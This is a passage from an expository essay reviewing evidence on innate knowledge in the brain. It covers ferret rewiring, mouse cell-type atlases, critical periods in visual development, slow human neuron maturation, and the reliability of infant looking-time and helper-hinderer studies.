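Experiments on ferrets tested more directly whether an area's input determines what it does. In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to light. Some responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired one side of ferrets'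 brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

These experiments show that the auditory cortex can learn to process vision, but not that it started out empty, since the new input could have replaced wiring that was useful for hearing. The rewired cortex was also less orderly than a normal visual cortex, which suggests that its original structure still mattered.

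Byrnes also cites circuits that seem to mix their inputs at random. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain. They combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. Some combinations will be useful by chance, and the next layer of neurons can learn to rely on them.

This arrangement would avoid the difficult problem of working out which connections in a network's earlier layers to change when it makes an error. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which traces the error back through the layers. Marblestone and colleagues argued that the brain probably has something similar. Byrnes is less sure, and points out that a random layer gives some of the same benefit when only the layer after it can learn.

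If the mixing is random, the next layer can do nothing useful until it has learned, even if knowledge there at birth would benefit the animal. The best evidence for randomness comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical individuals have differently wired mushroom bodies. Byrnes is not certain that the same is true of vertebrates. Some areas of the cortex also lack this kind of input layer, so the argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex as a whole.

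Newborn behaviour gives another reason to doubt that the cortex is useful at birth. Byrnes cites a 1991 article by John Morton and Mark Johnson, who concluded that newborns' behaviour comes mainly from structures below the cortex. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further, arguing that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also said developmental psychologists often credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

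This supports Byrnes's claim about whether the cortex produces anything useful, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex contains no innate knowledge. An inborn grammar, for example, could be present but inactive until a child is old enough to use it.

Byrnes says he is confident in the assumption mostly because it has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a good reason for him to keep using it, but others can't easily check it. He acknowledges that Steven Pinker, Joshua Tenenbaum and many evolutionary psychologists would probably disagree.

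### What the cell atlases add

If evolution put most of its detailed instructions below the cortex, the cells there might be unusually varied. Biologists can now test this by measuring which genes are active in individual cells. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 parts of the mouse brain into 4,998 cell types, 97% of which were types of neuron. The midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be at least as varied, because it supports the most sophisticated thinking.

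Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use this atlas, which they helped to produce, to argue that the two subsystems grow in different ways. They relate the number of cell types in a region, T, to its number of neurons, N, by a power law:

T = cNᵃ

The exponent a is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents were 0.5 and 1.2. A region with ten times as many neurons as another in the same subsystem would then have about three times as many types if both were learning regions, and about sixteen times as many if both were steering regions.

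Chen and Macosko think the learning subsystem grows by copying the same circuits. This lets it learn more without many new genetic instructions, and could explain how the human cortex became twice as large as the chimpanzee's in only about six million years. The steering subsystem grows by adding new circuits for particular jobs, many of which need their own cell types. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the distinction and thank him for help with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory.

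A second mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), found over 5,300 cell types. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain again had the most, even though the researchers had sampled far more cells from the cortex and related areas. But the types in those three regions were more alike than the types in the cortex or cerebellum, and a single cortical area contained more types than many individual groups of neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Much of the variety below the cortex therefore comes from having many small areas, each with its own types. This fits the idea of many special-purpose circuits better than it fits Chen and Macosko's description of the cell types as highly distinct.

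The number of cell types also depends on how researchers count them. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how estimates for one family of cortical neurons doubled or tripled from one study to the next. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* considers whether a model of how the brain is laid out during development could explain how so many types arise. If it can, some differences between cells may reflect where they formed more than what they do. Evidence from primates is still incomplete. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* notes the great variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the study sampled only small parts of each.

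Even if the counts are right, the variety of cells may have nothing to do with reward. One of Chen and Macosko's own examples is swallowing, in which a circuit in the lower brainstem coordinates dozens of muscles in sequence and adjusts them to the animal's breathing so that food does not enter the airway. They say there are hundreds of such inborn behaviours. Much of the variety could therefore serve reflexes and bodily regulation, which need not teach the cortex anything. Some of it could even belong to Spelke's core knowledge systems, if they are in the midbrain.

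Experiments that stimulate particular cells are more informative about reward. In rodents, activating different small groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or an urge to breathe. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. The rodent experiments are good evidence that specific cells produce specific drives, but the human cases are less clear because stimulating an adult's brain could also affect circuits shaped by learning.

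### What an inborn reward must already contain

Hunger requires almost no knowledge of the outside world, because the body can monitor its own supplies. Rewards and punishments for things outside the body, such as a reward for looking at faces, depend on detectors that already contain some information about those things. The mouse's circuit for detecting swooping birds works because birds attack from above and look larger as they approach. The mouse therefore has some innate knowledge, if that means information about the world that an animal has without learning it.

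Byrnes expects inborn visual detectors to respond to fairly simple patterns of shape and movement, and to be far less discriminating than modern image-recognition software. The mouse's detector responds to something dark that grows larger overhead. It contains no information about wings or nests, or about a bird continuing to exist after it disappears behind a tree. Spelke attributes that last kind of knowledge to the object system.

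The reward view still requires many small pieces of innate knowledge, which could add up to a considerable amount. Byrnes's list of things that inborn detectors might respond to includes faces, speech, snakes, heights, screams, nutritious food, good places to live and attractive mates. Leopold and Averbeck's account includes inborn biases toward important sights and sounds, as well as the drive to explore. But these pieces of knowledge are tied to particular responses, and an animal cannot combine them to reason about something new.

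A little inborn content can also help a learner acquire much more. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so the model can use these events to learn what hands look like. Because people tend to look at their hands when they use them, the model can then learn where someone is looking, with the help of a face detector. A defender of core knowledge could fairly reply that a detector for one thing moving another already contains part of what Spelke calls knowledge of objects and agents.

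It is not certain that people have an inborn fear of spiders. *Itsy bitsy spider* (Höhl, 2017) reports that six-month-olds show signs of stress when they see spiders or snakes, and concludes that the reaction is hereditary. Few babies will have had a bad experience with either animal, but six months is long enough for some learning. Heyes and colleagues (2020) argue that evolution prepared people to pay attention to certain threats and left the learning itself unchanged. If so, the genome might supply a detector that draws attention to spiders without making them frightening. This would still fit Byrnes's theory, because he thinks the steering subsystem controls attention as well as reward, but spiders would be a weaker example of innate reward.

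A theory that fits either result is hard to test. Marblestone calls it "very speculative" and says it is difficult to know which experiment to do next. Byrnes suggests finding an inborn detector for other members of an animal's species, tracing the cells it connects to, and studying them one by one. He is not sure where these cells are, or even whether the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus or a neighbouring structure.

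Evidence against the theory could come from an animal that responds, without relevant experience, to something no simple detector could pick out. The newly hatched chicks that treated a partly hidden triangle as whole come close, but a circuit that joins matching edges might explain this. A chick that had never seen one object hide another but still searched behind a screen for something that had disappeared would be harder to explain.

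## The case for an inherited timetable

The time limit in Byrnes's sketch of imprinting works because a chick usually sees its mother in its first hours. The case for an inherited timetable extends this idea to the rest of development. If genes control when each sense starts working and how long each part of the brain stays easy to change, they can influence what an animal learns without encoding that knowledge.

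A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose a connection has strength w, and each day it moves part of the way toward the strength x that would best suit that day's experience:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜ(xₜ − wₜ)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate on day t. If it is 0.1 for the first 30 days and zero afterwards, those 30 days determine about 96% of the final strength (1 − 0.9³⁰), and later experience has no effect. If the 30-day window comes a month later, with the same learning rule and the same world, the second month's experience determines the result instead.

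However, a timetable can only select from the experiences available. It works well if the right experience reliably arrives at the right time, but a chick that sees a red box in its first hours will follow the box.

### Why weak senses might help

Turkewitz and Kenny (1982), in *Limitations on input as a basis for neural organization and perceptual development*, argued that an infant's poor senses help it to understand the world. Psychologists had usually thought of these limitations as handicaps to overcome.

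Part of Turkewitz and Kenny's argument concerns the order in which the senses start working. In all the birds and mammals that researchers had studied by then, balance comes first, followed by touch, smell, hearing and sight. Turkewitz and Kenny thought that the developing senses compete for influence over the brain, and that a staggered start would let each one become organised before the next begins to interfere.

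They also thought that weak senses simplify a newborn's first learning problem, because there is less information to sort out and more of it belongs together. A baby who sees clearly only at close range, for example, mostly sees the person holding and talking to it, so the sight, sound and touch of that person arrive at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that the senses do compete. *The Effects of Early Eyelid Opening on the Development of Intersensory Relationships* (Kenny, 1984) describes kittens that responded appropriately to a visual cliff earlier than usual after experimenters clipped their whiskers. Newborn hamsters normally stop seeking warmth as smell begins to guide them, but they kept seeking it when experimenters damaged their sense of smell. Six-month-old infants recognised an object by sight if they had previously only looked at it, but showed no sign of recognising it if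 they had also handled it while looking at it.

Kenny then tested whether it matters when sight begins. A rat's eyelids normally stay sealed for about two weeks after birth, but she surgically opened some pups' eyelids on day 7. She measured how reliably the pups returned to the corner of the cage that had held their nest. Normal pups did this most often on day 14, but the pups with early sight continued to improve until day 20. When Kenny removed the visible nest shavings and left the smell, the two groups behaved alike, so early sight had apparently changed which cues the pups relied on.

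The theory also predicts that early sight does some harm, but Kenny found none that lasted. As adults, the rats learned a task that combined lights and sounds as quickly as normal rats did. Kenny suggested the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

### Closing one eye

The best evidence that timing matters comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the early 1960s. They sewed the lids of one eye shut in kittens, which let some light through but hid the shapes of objects, as a cataract does. Wiesel (1981) recalls in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that kittens that spent their first three months like this were blind in that eye when it was opened. The eye itself was healthy, and the cells that relay its signals to the cortex responded normally. But most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical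 area to receive signals from the eyes, responded only to the other eye. Closing one eye in an adult cat had no such effect.

The same thing happens in monkeys, where Hubel and Wiesel could see the physical change. Fibres carrying signals from the two eyes normally reach the cortex in alternating bands, each about half a millimetre wide. When one eye was closed early in life, the open eye's bands spread and the closed eye's bands shrank to narrow strips.

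The result depended heavily on the monkey's age. In the first six weeks, closing an eye for just a few days caused a substantial change. The effect was weaker at ten weeks. At one year, months of closure produced only a moderate change, and adults showed none. Opening the closed eye and closing the other could also reverse early changes. At three or six weeks, this switched nearly all the cells to the eye that had been closed first, but at one year it had no effect.

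Brief early experiences can therefore have lasting effects. One monkey had an eye closed for nine days, starting when it was 21 days old, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained some sight in the eye that had been closed, but most of the cortical cells that the researchers tested still did not respond to that eye.

Wiesel estimates that the critical period lasts three to four months in cats and perhaps five to ten years in humans, with the greatest risk in the first year. This would explain why cataracts can permanently damage a child's sight, whereas an adult who has had cataracts for years can see normally once a surgeon removes them.

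These experiments show that the same experience can have very different effects at different ages. They are weaker evidence that a timetable can replace innate structure. Hubel and Wiesel found that innate mechanisms make cells respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, and respond to both eyes. On their account, normal vision during the critical period mostly preserves existing connections.

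### How the window opens and closes

Hensch (2018), in *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods*, gives the leading account of how this works in the visual cortex. It centres on fast-firing neurons that contain a protein called parvalbumin. These neurons inhibit pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The account has four stages:

1. When an animal first opens its eyes, its parvalbumin neurons are still immature, and closing one eye has little effect on the balance between the two.
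2. The parvalbumin neurons mature, with help from visual experience and from proteins such as the growth factor BDNF. Their inhibition may make the firing of pyramidal neurons precise enough for connections to change according to which inputs are active together. The critical period begins.
3. If one eye now loses its view, the parvalbumin neurons react first. Within two days, in mice, enzymes start to break down the material around the cells, which may make connections easier to rearrange. The closed eye's connections weaken, and the open eye's connections strengthen more slowly.
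4. Molecular "brakes" then reduce the brain's capacity for change. Meshes called perineuronal nets finish forming around the parvalbumin neurons. Another brake, a protein called Lynx1, weakens the effect of acetylcholine, a chemical that promotes plasticity.

The adult cortex therefore still has some of the machinery for large changes, but actively restrains it.

Researchers have tested this account by trying to move the critical period. Mice that lack an enzyme for making GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, do not show the usual loss of response to a closed eye. *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex* reports that they do show it when given benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect. These drugs can also start the period early. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that mice given benzodiazepines responded to eye closure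 at 15 to 20 days old, before the normal critical period. Extra BDNF, a growth factor, also brought the period forward.

A genetic change can delay the start of the critical period. *Critical period regulation across multiple timescales* (Reh, Dias and colleagues, 2020) describes mice in which the critical period started late after *Clock*, a gene best known for its part in the body's daily rhythm, was deleted from the parvalbumin neurons alone. In adult animals, removing a brake on plasticity can restore it. Breaking up the perineuronal nets or deleting the gene for Lynx1 allows recovery from amblyopia, the poor vision that results when an eye loses its influence over the cortex early in life.

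Transplant experiments suggest that some inhibitory neurons carry their own developmental timetable. When researchers put immature inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into the visual cortex of adult mice, a new critical period begins about 34 days later. By then the transplanted cells are as old as the animal's own parvalbumin neurons were when the normal critical period began. *Precocious deposition of perineuronal nets on Parvalbumin inhibitory neurons transplanted into adult visual cortex* notes that inhibitory neurons from a different part of the embryonic brain do not have this effect.

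These experiments show that the brain controls the timing of its critical periods, partly through genes. But experience affects the timing too. Inhibition matures later in mice reared in the dark, and housing mice in large, stimulating cages can keep their visual cortex changeable into adulthood.

It is harder to show that the normal timing is good for learning. Cells that respond to both eyes normally come to prefer lines at the same angle through each eye, and Reh and colleagues report that shifting the critical period disrupts this matching. This is direct evidence that timing affects how the cortex develops, but the drugs and genetic changes that shift the period may also disturb development in other ways.

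### Whether there is an opening at all

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, reject the first half of Hensch's account. They think that vision changes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that researchers missed this because they measured only the relative strength of the two eyes.

At first, each side of the brain responds almost entirely to the opposite eye. If researchers close that eye during the first week of sight, responses to it still mature fairly normally. But responses to the open eye don't strengthen as they should, even though it can see perfectly well. The balance between the eyes therefore stays about the same, so the closure seems to have had no effect.

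Gorzek and Trachtenberg also cite recordings from mice in which excitation and inhibition are already balanced when the eyes open. They suggest that inhibition makes changes permanent instead of starting them. On their reading, transplanted neurons restore plasticity because closing an eye removes some of their input, which briefly frees the surrounding pyramidal neurons from inhibition. They point out that the mice given diazepam (a benzodiazepine) or extra BDNF do not develop normal binocular cells, so these treatments do more than turn on plasticity early.

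This objection is strong because it explains how the earlier experiments could have missed a real effect. Gorzek and Trachtenberg also give experience a more creative role than Hubel and Wiesel did, since they think vision builds well-matched binocular cells that could not develop without it. But they agree that some connections in the primary sensory areas become permanent. If they are right, the timetable depends on when each sense begins and when its connections become permanent, with no separate opening in between.

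### The order in which the brain matures

Human senses begin working in roughly the order Kenny describes. A fetus can hear for about the last three months of pregnancy but has almost nothing to see until birth.

The cortex also matures in a sequence. In mice, the areas for touch and hearing reach their most changeable period before the visual cortex, and areas for more complex functions come later still, all within about three weeks. Reh and colleagues note that the sequence matches the order in which parvalbumin neurons mature in each area. They propose that simple abilities have to settle before the brain can build complex ones from them, and that language in particular may depend on the proper staggering of these periods. Gorzek and Trachtenberg, by contrast, think the whole cortex starts learning as soon as signals from the senses reach it, and that plasticity does not pass from one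 area to another.

In humans, at least part of the timing seems not to depend on experience. Babies learn to specialise in the speech sounds of their own language during the first year. Babies born three months early hear speech outside the womb for three extra months, but they do not specialise any sooner.

The whole process is also unusually slow in humans. In *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, Libé-Philippot (2025) estimates that forming synapses, the connections between neurons, takes weeks in mice, months in macaques and about five to ten years in humans. The delay may be greatest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning.

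### Why human neurons take so long

When researchers transplant human neurons into a mouse's cortex, the neurons still develop at the slower human pace, so much of the timing must come from the cells themselves.

Two genes found only in humans, *SRGAP2B* and *SRGAP2C*, help cause the delay. They let a protein called SYNGAP1 build up at the synapse, where it slows maturation. *Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons* reports that reducing the genes' activity in transplanted human neurons greatly accelerated synapse development. According to Libé-Philippot, after 18 months the altered neurons had synapses as dense as those of a child aged five to ten.

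Another brake on maturation takes effect before the neurons exist. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* reports that, in the cells that produce neurons, certain factors hold back genes needed for maturity. When the researchers briefly blocked some of these factors, the neurons that formed afterwards matured early.

Many researchers think this slowness helps humans learn, because it gives experience more time to shape connections before they settle. In the learning rule above, a longer window with a lower learning rate would average over more days, so a few unusual days would matter less. In *Butterfly effects in perceptual development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) draw on children who gained sight late and on computer models to argue that early sensory limits also help development, calling them "scaffolds, rather than hurdles".

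But development might be slow simply because a large brain takes a long time to build. Human neurons are larger than those of other primates and form more synapses, so there is more to build. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the branches of transplanted human neurons at first grew more slowly than those of chimpanzee neurons but ended up more complex. Human cells also develop slowly in general. *Old enough to be a model* reports that human stem cells take two to three times as long as mouse cells to become neurons, partly because proteins last longer in human cells. On this view, children use the extra time to learn, but learning isn't the reason development is slow.

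General slowness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a twofold or threefold delay would not turn weeks into years. Human neurons also don't develop slowly in every respect. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans than in apes* compared neurons grown in laboratory dishes, outside a developing brain. Basic electrical properties differed little between the species, but genes involved in synapses became active later in the human cells. This suggests that evolution slowed particular steps. It does not show why, because a large brain might need its synapses to develop only after other parts are in place.

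One experiment nearly separates the two explanations. Mouse neurons given extra *SRGAP2C* matured more slowly, and Libé-Philippot reports that this improved learning. The mice were not growing human-sized brains, so they did not need the extra time for that. But their neurons also formed more connections, which could have improved learning regardless of timing.

A better test would change the speed of maturation while keeping the adult brain's size and wiring the same. If slow development helps learning, animals that mature quickly should be worse at learning as adults, or at coping with new situations. They should do just as well, and reach that level sooner, if development is slow only because the brain takes time to build.

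Changing the order of development without changing its total length would test Turkewitz and Kenny's theory more directly, because the demands of a large brain give no reason to expect hearing to develop before sight. Kenny's rat experiment was an early version of this test, and giving the adult rats a harder task might produce a clearer answer. Changing only the order is easier in artificial neural networks. Experiments on them can show whether a particular order helps a learner, but not whether that order evolved because of the benefit.

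## Whether infant looking-time studies show knowledge

Much of Spelke's evidence about human infants depends on how long they look at things. Many of these experiments use violation of expectation, in which infants see one event that fits a supposed rule and another that breaks it. If they look longer at the event that breaks the rule, researchers take this as a sign that the infants expected the rule to hold. Stahl and Kibbe (2022), who defend the method, note that thousands of studies have used it. The psychologist Markus Paulus argued in 2022 that his field should stop relying on it.

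### A ball that stays in the air

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which infants first watch a ball roll along a platform. As in the rod experiment, the researchers repeat this until the infants lose interest, which psychologists call habituation. The infants then see two new events, in both of which the ball takes the same new path. In one, a new platform supports the ball all the way. In the other, the platform is too short, and the ball rolls off the end and hovers in midair.

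Infants look longer at almost anything new, so the hovering ball must look no newer than the supported one. Here the ball's path is equally new in both events. Some studies make the expected event look newer. In the experiment where a hand kept making a detour after the barrier was gone, the detour was familiar and the direct reach was new, but infants still looked longer at the detour.

The method grew out of a disagreement with Piaget, who had found that infants younger than eight or nine months usually don't search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. But infants might fail to search because they cannot yet coordinate the movements to do so. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes how Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and another colleague avoided this problem in 1985. They habituated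 infants aged five and a half months to a screen that swung through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, and then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen completed its swing, as if the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box.

The infants had also just seen the full swing many times, and infants sometimes prefer familiar sights. Two papers from 2000, one of them about swinging screens, reported that infants looked longer at familiar or expected events. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly run the same experiment, has since planned a large study of when infants switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. However, infants did not look longer at the full swing in a control experiment where the box stood outside the screen's path. They should have done so if they simply preferred that movement.

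A later experiment with a toy rabbit had an even better control. Infants of the same age watched the rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. They looked longer when a tall rabbit failed to appear in the window than when a short rabbit passed below it, out of sight. Other infants first saw a pair of tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and a pair of short ones. This gave them a possible explanation for the tall rabbit's absence from the window, since one rabbit could have stopped before reaching it and the other come out on the far side. These infants looked equally long at the two events. Both groups saw the same test events, so the events' appearance alone cannot explain why only the first group looked longer at the tall rabbit.

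Margoni and colleagues accept that longer looking does not by itself show what infants expect, and that researchers must rule out simpler explanations. A few well-controlled experiments might still be unrepresentative of the field, especially if researchers were less likely to publish failures than successes.

### Surprise and novelty in 76 studies

Kunin and colleagues combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The studies tested expectations about objects, such as whether they are solid, or about agents, such as whether they act efficiently. Within each study, the researchers calculated two differences:

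surprise effect = time on first unexpected event − time on first expected event

novelty effect = time on first expected event − time on last familiar event

The second difference works as a measure of visual novelty because the expected event looks new but breaks no rule.

On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected, impossible event than at the expected one, which was new but ordinary. They looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the last familiar one. These effects are 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations of looking time, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. Ratios described the results better than differences in seconds, and each effect made infants look about a quarter longer. An infant who watched the last familiar event for 10 seconds would typically watch the expected event for about 12 seconds and the unexpected one for about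 15.

Kunin and colleagues found that different things made the novelty and surprise effects larger, which suggests that surprise is not just more novelty. The novelty effect was larger in studies that habituated infants than in those that showed every infant the familiar event a fixed number of times, but the surprise effect did not differ between the two. The surprise effect was larger in studies of younger infants, whereas age made no clear difference to the novelty effect.

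Data on individual infants also suggest that infants respond to the broken rule itself, or at least to something besides how much the scene has changed since the last event. Infants who lost interest quickly during habituation later responded more strongly to visual novelty, but not to unexpected events. This is better evidence than a comparison between studies, which can differ in many ways at once.

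### Small samples and missing studies

Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph had doubted that looking times were reliable enough to interpret. But the effect of an unexpected event was positive in 62 of the 76 studies, while the effect of visual novelty, which few psychologists dispute, was positive in 49. Random error would have produced positive and negative effects about equally often, unless many studies with negative effects were missing.

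Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of such publication bias. Less precise studies of surprise clearly tended to report larger effects, as they would if researchers published small studies only when the results were favourable, but studies of novelty showed no such pattern. A separate test found no excess of statistically significant results for either effect. Correcting for possible bias reduced the surprise effect from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another, both still reliably above zero.

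Effects this small require large samples. When every infant sees both events, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires roughly

n = 7.85/d²

The required sample is about 93 infants for an effect of 0.29, about 150 for 0.23 and about 285 for 0.17. The studies averaged 25 infants, which gives roughly a 30% chance of detecting the uncorrected effect. The real figures may be somewhat better, because researchers can average several test events and infants who look for a long time at one event often do so at another. Even so, many of the studies were too small to be convincing individually, so the meta-analysis supports the method more strongly than it supports any particular finding made with it.

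The 76 studies also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Shari Liu, who worked on the meta-analysis, wrote or co-wrote at least eight of the 33 papers that reported them. Kunin and colleagues had to leave out many papers that did not report the necessary numbers, including some in which infants preferred familiar events. Most of the studies they included were about agents. They found no clear difference between infants' expectations about agents and about objects, but they had much less evidence about objects.

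In 1992, Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds could do simple arithmetic. After watching a hand add a second doll to one hidden behind a screen, they looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal only one doll. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017) combined studies of this effect and found an average size of 0.34 standard deviations. They considered Wynn's result reliable but said the reason for it needed more research. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a critical blog post, objects that selective publication can inflate such averages and that several later studies had only just reached statistical significance. But 12 results were significant, close to the 11 predicted from the studies' estimated power, so the evidence of bias is again mixed.

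Infants' failures may be more informative. Wang and Kibbe (2024) reviewed evidence that infants can keep track of up to three hidden objects but fail completely with four. They seem to lose track of the whole set rather than remember three of the four. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish a real failure from a study too small to detect success, so Wang and Kibbe used Bayesian statistics, which compare how well each possibility fits the data. In 22 experiments with 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months, they found strong support for complete failure at four or more objects and moderate support for success with fewer. A general attraction to novelty would not obviously produce this sudden limit, but a system for tracking a few separate objects might. However, the infants were old enough to have learned a great deal.

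### Other signs of surprise

If infants are surprised, they should show it in other ways too. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, habituated six-month-olds to an object and then either openly presented a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time increased in both cases, but the infants looked at other people more often after the secret switch. Dunn and Bremner concluded that social looking was the better measure. Looking times can still be useful, but researchers can't tell from a long look alone whether an infant is surprised or has just seen something new.

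Adults' pupils widen when something surprises them. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens in infants aged 9 to 10 months. The infants saw sequences of three pictures that ended in a likely or an unlikely outcome. The sequences involved people's actions, number, the solidity of objects and whether objects hold together. On average, the infants' pupils did not widen more for unlikely outcomes in any of these areas.

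Michel and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 3,058 reasonable ways and still found no significant difference in 93% of them. Slightly fewer analyses gave a significant result when they randomly shuffled the labels "expected" and "unexpected" than when they used the real labels, so there may be a very small effect.

The study is weak evidence against infant knowledge because only 21 of the 65 infants tested gave usable data. A sample that small would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, which is twice the average Kunin and colleagues found for looking time. The same pictures had also produced a difference in electrical brain activity in an overlapping group of infants. But Michel and colleagues found no difference in looking time either, perhaps because each final picture lasted only five seconds.

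Pupil studies have also given mixed results. Four-month-olds' pupils widened when someone fed another person in an irrational way, and eight-month-olds' pupils widened when a train came out of a tunnel in a different colour. However, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) found that the pupils of 18-month-olds, but not 10-month-olds, responded to violations involving hidden objects. The method can therefore detect this kind of surprise at some ages, but it is still unclear whether the younger infants lacked the expectation or had it without their pupils showing it.

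Infants' behavior after a surprise is more encouraging for defenders of the method. Michel and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson in which infants explored more after an event violated their expectations, and seemed to test hypotheses about it. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe another experiment, in which infants spent more time touching and reaching into a box after an unexpected sample came out of it. They suggest that infants explore to find out how the surprising event happened. This fits the rabbit experiment, in which an explanation seemed to remove the infants' surprise.

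Reactions to surprise also differ consistently between children. *Stable individual differences in infants' responses to violations of intuitive physics* (Perez and Feigenson, 2021) reports that infants' responses to impossible events at 11 months were related to their responses at 17 months. Those responses also predicted how curious the children were about explanations at age three. Responses to ordinary events showed neither pattern, so the differences were not just in how long each child generally looked. Random error would not produce such lasting differences, but they could arise if some children were consistently quicker to notice exceptions to rules they had learned from experience.

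### Helpers and hinderers

Experiments on whether infants judge how others behave have a worse record. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet trying and failing to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the researchers later offered both characters, most infants aged 6 and 10 months reached for the helper. Infants' choices between each character and a neutral one suggested that they liked the helper and also disliked the hinderer. These experiments test what infants prefer, while the studies Kunin and colleagues combined test what infants expect to happen.

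The infants might have been responding to something simpler than help. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) attributes their choices to conspicuous events in the puppet show, particularly the climber's bouncing, which may have made the character associated with it more attractive. Hamlin (2015) responded in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked toward its goal. She found that the climber's gaze influenced the infants' preference. This supports a social explanation, but only if the preference itself is reliable.

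Other laboratories had trouble reproducing it. In a related experiment from 2011, 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to repeat this result and failed (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015). Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone tried the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of their 32 infants chose the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020).

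ManyBabies, with Hamlin among the researchers, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Other infants saw characters push an object that had no goal, and 55.9% of them chose the character that had pushed it up the hill. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

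With a sample of this size, the first figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference as strong as the 75% in the box study. It could have missed a slight preference, or one that appears at a later age. Lucca and colleagues recognise these possibilities, and their finding applies only to the hill experiment.

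Hamlin has since found a preference for helpers in a different experiment. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested infants over Zoom with recorded puppet shows. A puppet dropped its ball, and other puppets either returned it or took it away. The infants looked more at puppets that had always helped than at ones that had always hindered. Because the researchers used videos and a fixed procedure, they could not influence the infants in person. However, *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events* reports that infants in pilot tests over Zoom were easily distracted by their home surroundings, so the researchers in that study measured only ten seconds of looking.

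The preference in the ball experiment was fragile. Woo and colleagues made some puppets act out of character in one of their five actions. When the exception came last, the infants preferred the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in others. When it came first, they showed no preference. If the infants were judging the puppets' characters, a single exception was enough to confuse them. They may instead have liked looking at a puppet they associated with a pleasant event.

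Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find a reliable preference for helpers across many kinds of experiment. But even when past studies combined show a convincing average effect, a well-known experiment may still fail when many laboratories repeat it from a common plan. The same caution applies to the favourable meta-analysis of looking times, so the classic experiments on hidden and unsupported objects also need to be repeated in this way.

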